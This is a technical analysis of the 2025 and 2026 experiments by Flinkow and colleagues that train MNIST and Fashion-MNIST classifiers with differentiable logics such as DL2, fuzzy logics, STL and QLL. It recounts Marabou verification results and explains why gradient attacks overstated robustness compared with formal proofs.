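DL2's original robustness formula requires the correct class to have a probability of at least 0.52. Marabou did not support softmax in the mode the researchers needed, so they put the threshold on the logit instead, and they acknowledge that this makes the specification harder to interpret. A logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 if the other nine logits are 0, 0.1 if they are also 3, and about 0.0001 if they are 10.

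### The counts at five radii

The first three measures come from the full test set at ε = 0.4:

| Network | Prediction accuracy | Random pass rate | Attack pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.50% | 90.88% | 79.68% |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 100% | 100% |

For the verifier, the paper prints the number of proofs and the number of queries that finished in time. Marabou is complete, so a finished query without a proof is a refutation, and the missing queries are timeouts. That is enough to reconstruct the full counts for the 500 images:

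| Network | ε | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Proved, as published (share of answered queries) | Proved, share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 195 | 196 | 109 | 49.87% | 39.0% |
| Baseline | 0.2 | 3 | 441 | 56 | 0.68% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 99.80% | 99.0% |
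| DL2 | 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 92.98% | 76.8% |
| DL2 | 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 55.29% | 36.6% |
| DL2 | 0.35 | 117 | 228 | 155 | 33.91% | 23.4% |
| DL2 | 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 20.51% | 14.6% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.1 | 498 | 1 | 1 | 99.80% | 99.6% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.2 | 368 | 29 | 103 | 92.70% | 73.6% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.3 | 157 | 144 | 199 | 52.16% | 31.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.35 | 84 | 225 | 191 | 27.18% | 16.8% |
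| Fuzzy logic | 0.4 | 27 | 266 | 207 | 9.22% | 5.4% |

Excluding timeouts from the denominator raises the published percentages most at the middle radii. At ε = 0.3, the published figure for fuzzy logic is 52%, but Marabou proved the specification for only 31% of the images. At ε = 0.4, including the timeouts lowers the figure by less than 4 points.

This pattern may arise because queries are slowest in medium-sized regions, where the specification only just holds or only just fails. In a small region Marabou's bounds are tight and it finds a proof quickly, while in a large region violations are common and easy to find. For the DL2 network, the unknowns rise from 4 at ε = 0.1 to 169 at ε = 0.3 and then fall to 144. The baseline's slow queries came at smaller radii, and from ε = 0.3 upwards Marabou refuted the specification for every image within the time limit.

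The true rate cannot rise as the radius grows, because each region contains all the smaller ones around the same image. The table shows how steep the fall is. Both logic-trained networks faced attacks at ε = 0.4 throughout training. Around three quarters of their images have proofs at ε = 0.2, but most of those images have none at ε = 0.4. These results could suggest training at a larger radius than 0.2 to get guarantees at 0.2, though the experiment has no network trained at 0.2 for comparison.

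Either network could be the better one at ε = 0.4, even though DL2's published percentage is more than twice that of fuzzy logic. DL2 has more proofs but also more refutations, and fuzzy logic has more unknowns. The true rate among the 500 images is between 14.6% and 43.4% for DL2 and between 5.4% and 46.8% for fuzzy logic. Only one network was trained with each logic, and a second training run might reverse the order.

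### Timeouts account for the smaller part of the gap

At ε = 0.4, the gap for the DL2 network is 100 − 14.6 = 85.4 percentage points, of which refuted images contribute 56.6 and unknowns 28.8. For the fuzzy-logic network, the gap is 94.6 points, with 53.2 from refuted images and 41.4 from unknowns.

If every unknown query had ended in a proof, the DL2 network would have 217 proofs out of 500 (43.4%) and the fuzzy-logic network 234 (46.8%). Both would still be more than 50 points below their attack pass rates, a gap far larger than the sampling error.

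More computing time would narrow the range. Verification took 18 hours and 53 minutes for 7,500 queries. If the queries ran one after another, the 1,425 timeouts used almost 12 of those hours, and the answered queries took about four seconds each on average. The two logic-trained networks at ε = 0.4 account for 351 of the timeouts. Giving each of these 351 queries five minutes would take at most about 29 hours on the same machine.

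For each of the two networks, Marabou found violations for 29 images at ε = 0.2 and for one at ε = 0.1. Those violations also lie inside the regions for ε = 0.4, so the attack missed violations that needed only half, and in one case a quarter, of the pixel change it was allowed.

This reading assumes that the attack and the verifier searched the same regions. The paper defines a region by ε alone, which would let a black pixel go down to −0.4. If the attack kept pixels between 0 and 1, as attacks on images often do, and the Marabou queries did not, then the attack could not have found some of the refuting inputs.

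### How little the attack found

The baseline is a cleaner test of the attack because verification left no unknowns at ε = 0.4. Marabou found a violation around all 500 images, so the true satisfaction rate in the sample is 0. Yet the attack failed on 79.68% of the test set. If the sample is typical, the attack missed an existing violation for about 398 of the 500 images.

AutoPGD looks even weaker when compared with random sampling. The random pass rate in this experiment uses one random input per image, and 9.12% of those inputs violated the specification. AutoPGD, with dozens of steps and at least three restarts, found violations for 20.32% of images. If violations were equally common around every image, three random inputs per image would have found them for about 25%. They probably aren't equally common, so the real figure would be lower, but the gradient search still did surprisingly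 little better than a single random input.

The attacks may have failed because of poor settings, as Flinkow and colleagues suggest. The workshop slides *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) give a more specific cause, that the DL2 loss is flat wherever the specification holds. The fuzzy loss is also flat there. Under either loss, a search that starts at an input with z = 8 never moves, and only another random start can help.

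The results for the logic-trained networks fit this account well, since all 10,000 random inputs satisfied the specification. If AutoPGD's starting points were similar, nearly every search began where the loss was flat and ended where it started. In that case, a 100% pass rate under attack is no more informative than a 100% pass rate on random inputs.

It may also explain why training stopped before the network fully satisfied the specification, since training uses the same search. Once all the random starts satisfy the specification, training no longer pushes the network to satisfy it, even if more than half of the regions still contain violations.

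Flinkow and Monahan propose replacing max(3 − z, 0) with a smooth version called softplus, log(1 + e^(3 − z)). Its slope at z = 8 is only about 0.007, but that is enough for PGD, which normally uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate in regions of this shape. For this one formula, the attack could also minimise z directly. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues reran the specification with other settings and a second attack whose loss does not go flat.

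### Two explanations that do less work

Flinkow and colleagues add that even a perfect attack during training would give no formal guarantee. This is correct, but it explains why the verified rate is low, not why it differs from the pass rate under attack. A perfect attack in testing would have found all 283 violations around the DL2 network's images, so the pass rate would have equalled the true rate, however low.

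They attribute the baseline's surprisingly high attack pass rate to the specification, which only requires the correct digit's logit to be at least 3. A network can meet it trivially by giving all ten digits high logits. This is a weakness in the formula, but it can't be the main reason for the 79.68% pass rate. Marabou refuted the specification around every sampled image, so the baseline did not satisfy it there, even trivially. High logits may have made violations rarer and so harder for a near-random search to find.

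Adding the same constant to all ten logits changes neither the predicted digit nor any probability, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Within a bounded region, z has a lowest value, so a large enough constant raises it above 3. Editing ten numbers in the last layer could therefore make any of these networks satisfy the specification around any finite set of images, without making it more robust in the ordinary sense.

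The experiment's figures hint at the problem, since the DL2 network mislabels about 7% of the test images and those images also passed the attack. In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues state that the formula bounds a single logit and does not prevent label changes.

In 2025 they suggest also requiring the other nine logits to stay below the threshold, which would raise the number of queries per image from 1 to 10. Classification robustness, which requires the correct logit to be the largest, would solve the same problem with nine comparisons and without softmax or a second run of the network. They had set it aside because they wrote it with "arg max", which has no useful gradient. Writing it as separate comparisons avoids this problem.

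The comparison between attack and verifier is still fair, because both test the same formula and the attack missed violations of it. But the flaw limits what a proof shows, since the DL2 network may mislabel inputs near even the 73 proved images.

### What training with a logic loss gained

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan's poster about the experiment, *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, describes the guarantees as "significantly lower than what is reported in training". That is a fair summary, but the improvement over the baseline is large, however the timeouts are counted. At ε = 0.2, the baseline satisfies the specification for at most 59 of the 500 images, even if all its unknowns hold. The DL2 network satisfies it for at least 384 and the fuzzy-logic network for at least 368. At ε = 0.4, the baseline satisfies it for exactly 0 images, the DL2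 network for at least 73 and the fuzzy-logic network for at least 27. Prediction accuracy was 3.4 points lower than the baseline's for DL2 and 1.6 points lower for fuzzy logic.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Part of it could come from a general rise in the logits, which would help only on this specification. A simple control would be to add a constant to the baseline's outputs and run Marabou again. The loss of accuracy shows that the logic-trained networks differ from the baseline by more than a constant, but those other differences may not have contributed to the gain.

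The baseline also never trained on attacked inputs. Training a network on attacked images with only the ordinary prediction loss would have shown how much of the improvement came from the logic. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this kind of training makes more regions provable, but it leaves open whether DL2 or fuzzy logic is the reason.

### The same decline in a teaching example

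Verified rates fall so reliably as the radius grows that *The Vehicle Tutorial* by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023) sets measuring them as an exercise. Its example command for MNIST uses ε = 0.005, one eightieth of the largest radius above. Vehicle's chapter on retraining, *Property-Driven Training*, uses a very small Fashion-MNIST classifier. Vehicle and a verifier prove robustness for 413 of 500 images at the smallest radius. The count falls to 149, 19 and then 0 as the radius grows.

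The decline resembles that of the MNIST baseline, which went from 195 proofs to 3 and then to 0. The percentages in the tutorial (82.6%, 29.8%, 3.8% and 0%) use all 500 images as the denominator, so a timeout would count against the network. They are therefore comparable with the last column of the recount above, but not with the published MNIST percentages. The chapter doesn't separate refuted images from unknown ones and has no attack results, so it can't show a gap between attack-tested and verified satisfaction.

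According to the tutorial, a larger radius is desirable because it makes new images more likely to fall inside a region with a proof. Flinkow and colleagues are more cautious, noting that verifying all 10,000 MNIST test images would still guarantee nothing about unseen data. Their caution seems right for handwriting, even at ε = 0.4. Two people's sevens will usually differ at some pixel by nearly the full range from black to white, which puts each outside the other's region.

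To recover the lost proofs, the chapter considers three ways to retrain the network. The first adds random images from each region to the training data, with the original image's label. Some of these labels are wrong if a region crosses the true boundary between two classes, and nearly identical images can get different labels where two regions overlap. The second trains on attacked images, which avoids relying on fixed samples, but the standard version optimises only one definition of robustness. The third uses a logic loss to extend this method to any formula that Vehicle can express, and the chapter includes working code for it. The chapter does not report how many of the 500 images the verifier can prove after retraining.

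## Robustness on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in 2026: two attacks and a verifier

The 2025 experiment suggested, but could not confirm, that its attack failed because the attack loss was flat wherever the specification held. Flinkow and colleagues tested this better in their 2026 study of QLL by attacking each network twice, first with the logic used to train it and then with QLL, whose loss has a slope even where the specification holds. They also ran the verifier Marabou on the same networks. If the first attack fails where the second succeeds, robustness can't explain the failure.

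### One design for every logic

The networks use much the same small convolutional design as the 2025 networks. The comparison covers DL2, four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager), STL, QLL and a baseline trained only on the labels. STL is Signal Temporal Logic, a language for signals that change over time, but these specifications use only its comparisons and its "and".

For each logic, the researchers trained five networks from different random seeds and reported the average and standard deviation. All the networks were trained with the same optimiser and learning rate for 100 passes through the data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, AutoPGD ran with 20 steps and 2 restarts. Marabou again had 30 seconds per query and was run on a fixed random subset of the test images. Almost all the averages are multiples of 0.2%, which fits a subset of 100 images. With a subset that small,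 chance can move a verified rate by up to about ten percentage points.

Two of the specifications concern robustness. Classification robustness requires the logit of the true class to remain the largest, here at ε = 0.2. Strong classification robustness requires that logit to stay above a threshold δ. The strong specification uses the 2025 formula with a radius of 0.1 and a lower threshold, 0.7 instead of 3 on MNIST.

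### How QLL scores a formula

QLL, short for Quantitative Linear Logic, counts any loss at or below 0 as satisfied. The comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, without DL2's cut-off at 0, and "not" reverses the sign. If two formulas have losses a and b, then

- a and b: (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- a or b: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

The larger p is, the closer these come to the maximum and minimum.

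The handwritten 7 from earlier has a score of 2 for "7", 3 for "1" and 6 for "9". The two comparisons have losses of 1 and 4, and at p = 1 QLL's "and" combines them into log(e + e⁴) ≈ 4.05. About 95% of the gradient goes to the worse comparison and 5% to the other, so improving either one lowers the loss. If training raises "7" to 6 and lowers "9" to 4, the losses become −3 and −2, and the "and" gives about −1.69. DL2 would give a loss of 0 here, with no gradient. QLL still has a gradient, and 73% of it comes from the comparison with "9", the closest competing class.

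The smoothness means losing another property, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" on the real numbers can be shadow-lifting, give the same value however its parts are grouped, and give "A and A" the same value as A. In STL the value depends on the grouping, while in QLL "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p. With ten comparisons the excess is at most (log 10)/p, which is 0.46 at p = 5, the setting used for most of the QLL results below.

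For classification robustness, Flinkow and colleagues write the formula as a comparison of the true class y with all ten classes, including itself. With zᵢ for the logit of class i, the loss is

(1/p) · log(sum of e^(p(zᵢ − z_y)) over all classes i).

At p = 1 this is exactly cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers. At p = 5 it is the cross-entropy of logits multiplied by 5, divided by 5. The resemblance is partly deliberate, since the developers of QLL wanted operations that machine learning already uses. It also means that the QLL attack on this specification is close to the ordinary attack in robustness research, which maximises cross-entropy. (The comparison of y with itself keeps this loss slightly above 0 at any finite p, so here the rule "at or below 0 means satisfied" is exact only in the limit.)

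### Classification robustness under both attacks

The MNIST results at ε = 0.2 are percentages averaged over the five networks. The refuted column is the percentage left after subtracting the proved and unknown cases.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Random pass rate | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
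| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |

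The Gödel networks pass 94.7% of the attacks that use Gödel logic and 0.3% of those that use QLL. Only the attack loss differs; the weights, the radius and the number of steps are the same. The gap between attack and proof is 94.7 percentage points with the Gödel loss and 0.3 with QLL. Timeouts explain almost none of the larger gap, since Marabou left only 0.4% of the queries open.

The Gödel attack found violations for 5.3% of the images, hardly better than random inputs, 4.7% of which violated the specification. The networks mislabel 2.5% of the test images, and these violate the specification without any perturbation. Marabou refuted the specification for 84.2% of the images at ε = 0.1, half the region's radius, so many of the violations the attack missed were well inside the region.

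Training with a fuzzy logic seems to have had almost no effect. All four kinds of network match the baseline in accuracy, fail nearly every QLL attack and have no proofs. One would expect this if the search during training rarely found a violation to correct. Networks trained with the product logic did as badly as the others, even though its "and" is shadow-lifting. This weakens Flinkow and colleagues' reading of the poor fuzzy results as support for shadow-lifting, which most fuzzy logics lack.

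For DL2, the attack and the verifier together give a narrower range for the true rate of constraint satisfaction than either does alone. Marabou refuted 63.2% of the images and left 26.4% unknown, while the QLL attack found violations for 76.9%. If the subset is typical, about 14 of those 26.4 points are images around which a short search can find a violation. The true rate then lies between 10.4% and 23.1%, whereas the verifier's results alone would allow up to 36.8%.

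The 21.8-point gap for the QLL networks is made up differently. The attack again broke more images (32.2%) than Marabou refuted (24.0%), but Marabou left more than enough images undecided to account for the whole gap. The totals therefore don't show that the attack missed any violations, although they can't rule it out. At ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the specification for 88.2% of the images and timed out on only 0.8%.

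Flinkow and colleagues cite as an advantage of QLL that the gap between attack-tested and verified satisfaction is consistently smaller after QLL training. On this specification, that is true when each network is attacked using the logic it was trained with. Under the QLL attack, however, the gap is 0.3 points for the Gödel networks and 21.8 for the QLL networks, because the Gödel networks fail both the attack and the verification. A network can therefore have a small gap without being robust, since the gap only measures how closely the attack result matches the verified one.

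Fashion-MNIST, again at ε = 0.2 but without the fuzzy logics, shows the same pattern at lower levels:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 12.0 |
| STL | 84.6 | 70.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| QLL | 79.5 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 23.2 | 40.0 | 36.8 |

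QLL is the only logic with any proofs, and its prediction accuracy is 7.9 points below the baseline's. On the QLL networks, the attack found violations for 59.9% of the images and Marabou found them for 40.0%, so roughly 20% of the images are probably violations that Marabou left as unknown. Within 30 seconds, the complete verifier found fewer violations than 20 steps of gradient search with a suitable loss. Running the attack first and the verifier only on the images that survive would have avoided many of the timeouts.

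### What the clipping does

DL2 scores classification robustness as the sum of max(zᵢ − z_y, 0) over the other classes. Like the DL2 loss of 2025, this sum is flat wherever the specification holds. *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, slides, January 2026) lists a signed scale and derivatives that never vanish among its ideas for a new logic. The March version of QLL, by Flinkow and Monahan, got its slope from softplus instead, but the published version uses the plain difference.

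The STL networks passed 68.5% of their own attacks on MNIST, although at most 4.0% of the images could satisfy the specification. Flatness does not explain this, because STL is also signed and its loss does not go flat. Flinkow and colleagues compare the gradients of the STL and QLL versions of "and" with the gradient of the exact maximum, and the STL gradient deviates from it quite strongly in both direction and size. So the STL attack probably had a gradient to follow, but often a poor one. The results also varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 34.9 points.

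Strong classification robustness allows a cleaner test because it contains a single comparison and no "and". The DL2 loss is max(δ − z_y, 0), and the loss for both STL and QLL is δ − z_y. Clipping is the only difference. (The QLL formula in the study's appendix has the two terms the wrong way round and would reward a logit below δ, but the verified rates leave little doubt that the code had them right.)

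| Data | Training | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Baseline | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 83.8 | 14.2 |
| MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 46.6 | 29.2 |
| MNIST | STL and QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | – | 1.5 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | STL and QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

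For Fashion-MNIST, the study gives the radius as 0.1 beside the results but 0.2 in its list of settings, so those rows are hard to compare with other results. STL and QLL share a row because their figures are identical, including the standard deviations. Since they use the same loss and settings, they count as one result, not two confirmations. Their tie is also an exception to the study's main claim that QLL reaches substantially higher verified rates than every competitor on every constraint.

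The DL2 networks on MNIST repeat the 2025 pattern. They pass every attack that uses the DL2 loss, yet Marabou found violations on 46.6% of the images. The QLL attack, with the same steps and restarts, found violations on about 37.3%, which confirms that the flat DL2 loss hid most of them. The QLL attack may have missed a few, but the remaining difference is within sampling error.

It is less clear why the unclipped loss produces so many more proofs. Once the logit at the tested input reaches δ, the clipped loss provides no gradient for either the search for violations or the weight update. The unclipped loss keeps falling as the logit rises, so training builds a margin whether or not the search finds a violation. Training a network with QLL for the search and DL2 for the weight update would separate the two effects. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the signed loss also helps because its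 range is a better match for cross-entropy.

Raising all the logits together could also relieve the constant pressure from this formula, just as it could have satisfied the 2025 formula. The last layer adds a trainable bias to each logit. Lowering δ − z_y raises the bias of the true class, and over a batch with similar numbers of all ten digits, it raises all ten biases about equally. The prediction loss does not counteract this shift. Training on MNIST took about 11,800 steps, and the optimiser can move a weight by roughly 0.001 per step, so the biases could rise by several units, while the threshold is 0.7. Some of the 93.4% may come from such a shift. The study reports no test of classification robustness for these networks.

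Strong classification robustness is therefore poor evidence about robustness, though it is good evidence about clipping. The 46.0% and 23.2% from the first specification are more informative about robustness, because adding the same amount to every logit cannot help a network satisfy that specification.

### Earlier cases of blinded attacks

Researchers studying adversarial attacks had met a similar problem years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

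One of their techniques handles a network step that has no useful gradient. The attack computes the output as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The QLL attack does much the same to the loss instead of the network.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a blinded attack, including random sampling that finds violations when gradient-based attacks do not. The CIFAR-10 rule in the 2024 comparison clearly showed this sign. The Gödel networks of 2026 come close to it, with 4.7% violations among random inputs and 5.3% under attack.

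The two defences that did not depend on useless gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which finds a bad input with a gradient search and trains on it with the ordinary prediction loss. QLL's loss for classification robustness is cross-entropy with rescaled logits, so QLL training on this specification is nearly the same method, plus a prediction loss on the clean images. This suggests that QLL succeeds here because it returns to a loss that already worked in 2018. As in 2025, the experiment lacks ordinary adversarial training as a control. If adversarial training matched QLL's 46.0%, little of QLL's advantage over DL2 would come from the logic. QLL would still be useful for extending that loss to formulas that have no standard loss.

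Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found another way in which training can defeat an attack without making the network robust. They tested two cheap defences on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different clean images. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly under PGD:

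| Training | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Here the networks themselves had changed. Their loss had many local maxima around each image, and most searches got stuck on one. The Gödel networks of 2026 were not protected in this way, since an attack with 20 steps and 2 restarts succeeded on 99.7% of the images once it used the right loss.

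Flinkow and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using AutoPGD. But a better step size does not help when the gradient is zero, and two restarts are very few by the standard of Mosbach and colleagues. A longer attack might well bring the QLL networks' 67.8% closer to the formally verified 46.0%.

### How secure is QLL's lead?

The results behind these averages vary widely between seeds. DL2's verified rate for classification robustness on MNIST averages 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. With five networks, those figures are possible only if one network has proofs for nearly half the images and the other four for almost none. QLL averages 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, so that one DL2 network did about as well as the average QLL network. The difference between the two averages is about 2.5 times its standard error, so QLL's lead is probably real, but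 its size is very uncertain.

All the logics used the same learning rate and the same factor of 0.5 in the formula that balances the two losses, and none had its settings tuned. QLL therefore gained no advantage from extra tuning, but the shared settings may suit some logics badly.

DL2 is at a more specific disadvantage because the 2026 study maximises the loss of the formula itself for every logic. DL2's original search uses the negated formula, which avoids the flat region. The results are therefore a fair test of the clipped loss as an attack loss, but not of DL2 as Fischer and colleagues designed it. Training DL2 with its original search would show how much of its deficit comes from the change of search.

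The attack results may favor the QLL networks, because the stronger attack uses the QLL loss and only those networks were trained against it. Their two attack results, 67.7% and 67.8%, come from the same attack with different random starts. QLL also ranks above DL2 on verification alone. Marabou proved 46.0% for QLL on MNIST and 23.2% on Fashion-MNIST, while DL2 would reach only 36.8% and 12.0% even if every unknown query had ended in a proof.

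Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative because the networks are small and the constraints simple. They say their biggest limitation is that they cannot adequately explain why QLL does so well. Capucci and colleagues describe their adequacy theorem as a first step towards justifying the belief that success in training should help verification. A theorem that covered whole regions, not just single inputs, would save a lot of computing time, since verification took about 8 days and 19 hours across all the experiments in the 2026 study, compared with about 3 days and 17 hours for training.

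## Keeping clothing and footwear apart: how much of the gap is timeouts

The 2026 study of QLL also includes a specification about groups of classes. For the DL2 networks, this specification is proved on about a third of the images, refuted on about a third and unknown on the rest, which makes it useful for working out how much of the gap comes from timeouts.

Flinkow and colleagues take five of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes as clothing (T-shirt, pullover, dress, coat and shirt) and three as footwear (sandal, sneaker and ankle boot). The specification is

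for every x′ in B(x, 0.1) and every class i in the opposite group, f(x′)_y ≥ f(x′)ᵢ.

For a picture of a shirt, the "shirt" score must be at least as high as the scores for the three kinds of footwear. That is three comparisons, or five if the picture shows footwear, while classification robustness needs nine. Any network that satisfies classification robustness around an image also satisfies this specification there, but the reverse is not true. If "shirt" scores 2, "coat" 5 and every kind of footwear 1, the specification holds even though the network classifies the shirt as a coat. The network could also classify it as a bag, since trousers and bags belong to neither group. The specification is also stricter than its purpose requires. If the "sneaker" score rises to 3, the network still classifies the shirt as a coat, which is clothing, but the specification fails because "sneaker" scores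 higher than "shirt".

The baseline rarely confuses clothing and footwear. It mislabels 12.6% of the test images, but 99.9% of random inputs from the regions satisfy the specification.

### Results at each softness setting

The design is the same as in the robustness experiments. STL has a softness parameter like QLL's p. For both logics, 1 is the softest setting here and 10 the hardest. All figures are average percentages.

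| Training | Setting | Prediction accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 79.2 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | – | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
| STL | 1 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 | 34.4 |
| STL | 2 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 57.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| STL | 5 | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
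| STL | 10 | 87.1 | 99.8 | 56.1 | 26.6 | 38.6 | 34.8 |
| QLL | 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| QLL | 2 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 90.4 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| QLL | 5 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| QLL | 10 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 88.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 |

The baseline's 19.0% has a standard deviation of 0, so all five networks had proofs for the same share of images. This is probably because the specification places no requirement on trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of the full test set, so every network satisfies it on those images. If 19 of 100 sampled images show trousers or bags, the baseline networks had no proofs for the other 81.

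Every row includes these 19 free percentage points. Of the remaining images, Marabou proved the specification for 0% with the baseline, 15% with DL2, 8–12% with STL and 84–97% with QLL. The study's headline figures, 97.4% for QLL and 31.0% for DL2, therefore understate QLL's lead. The DL2 figure is an average over five networks that vary widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Since no network can score below 19%, one of the five must have proofs for more than 60% of the images, while the other four average 23% at most.

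Within QLL, the softest setting has the most proofs. The harder settings have only slightly more refutations, so nearly all of the difference is in the unknowns. The true rate could therefore be about the same at all four settings, with networks trained at the harder settings just taking longer to verify. Chance may also have helped the softest setting, because the verified rates at the other three vary by about 12 points between seeds.

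One reason for QLL's success here may be the missing comparison of the true class with itself. For a shirt, the QLL loss is

(1/p) · log(sum of e^(p(zᵢ − z_shirt)) over the three footwear classes i).

In classification robustness, comparing the true class with itself keeps the loss above 0, and the loss falls more slowly as the network's margin grows. The loss here has no such floor, and raising the "shirt" score by 1 always lowers it by 1, however far ahead that score already is, so training keeps widening the distance between the groups. As in classification robustness, adding a constant to all ten scores does not lower the loss.

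STL's loss is also signed, yet its own attacks found violations for only 0.2% of images, no better than random inputs. The study doesn't explain this, but a possible cause is that STL's "and" returns 0 whenever its worst part is 0. For this reason, Flinkow and colleagues had to leave the true class's comparison with itself out of the STL version of classification robustness. If the code for this specification fills in zeros for comparisons that don't apply to an image, the STL loss would be flat wherever the specification holds, like DL2's. That would explain why the STL rows resemble the DL2 row and why the softness setting makes little difference to them.

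### Dividing the DL2 gap

The DL2 networks pass 99.8% of their own attacks and have proofs for 31.0% of the images, a gap of 68.8 percentage points. The other columns divide it as follows:

1. Switching to the QLL attack lowers the pass rate from 99.8% to 61.8%. The stronger attack therefore exposes violations for 38.0 points of the gap, which leaves 30.8.
2. Marabou refuted 32.4% of the images, but many of these are probably among the 38.2% that the QLL attack broke. If the two sets overlap as much as possible, the refutations take nothing more off the remaining 30.8 points. If they overlap as little as the totals allow, the refutations account for all 30.8.
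3. Whatever is left, somewhere between 0 and 30.8 points, is the part that neither the attack nor the verifier has decided.

Timeouts therefore explain at most 45% of the gap. That bound would be 53% using Marabou's results alone, which leave 36.6% of the images unknown, but the attack found violations for some of the images on which Marabou timed out.

These parts do not add up exactly because the attack rates come from all 10,000 test images and the proofs from a small subset. The refuted and unknown shares sum to 69.0, close to the expected 68.8 + 0.2, but this does not guarantee that the subset is typical. With so few images, the attack's lead over Marabou (38.2% against 32.4%) may also be chance. Running the attack on the same images as the verifier and counting the overlap would settle both questions with very little extra work.

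The undecided images withstood the stronger attack, but some of the 30.8 points are probably violations that 20 steps and 2 restarts were too few to find. On the baseline, Marabou refuted the specification for 98% of the sampled images to which it applies, or about 78% of the full test set. The QLL attack broke 64.2%, so it missed violations around roughly one image in seven. Sampling error can't explain this, because Marabou refuted nearly every image it could have refuted. A mismatch between the regions searched, as was possible in 2025, could explain it.

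For the QLL networks at the softest setting, the gap is 2.0 points, and 2.0% of the images are unknown. The attack found violations on 0.6% of the images and Marabou refuted 0.6%, so the totals give no sign that the attack missed any. At the harder settings the gap grows to 8.6–11.8 points, and timeouts again account for almost all of it. For the baseline, timeouts can account for at most 1.8 of the 16.8 points between the QLL attack and the proofs.

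### Where the unknowns come from

A complete verifier has to split cases only on unstable neurons, whose input can fall on either side of zero within the region. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a worst case of 2ᵁ combinations for a ReLU network with U unstable neurons, so making 20 of them stable cuts that number by a factor of about a million. If the first layer of the networks in this study moves its filters two pixels at a time, that layer alone has about 700 ReLU neurons, even though the networks are tiny by current standards.

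The radius ε affects how many neurons are unstable. In the first layer, the width of a neuron's input range is proportional to ε. If the input is 0.25 at the original image and can move by 0.4 at ε = 0.1, it ranges from −0.15 to 0.65, and the neuron is unstable. At ε = 0.05 it ranges from 0.05 to 0.45, and the verifier can treat the neuron as linear.

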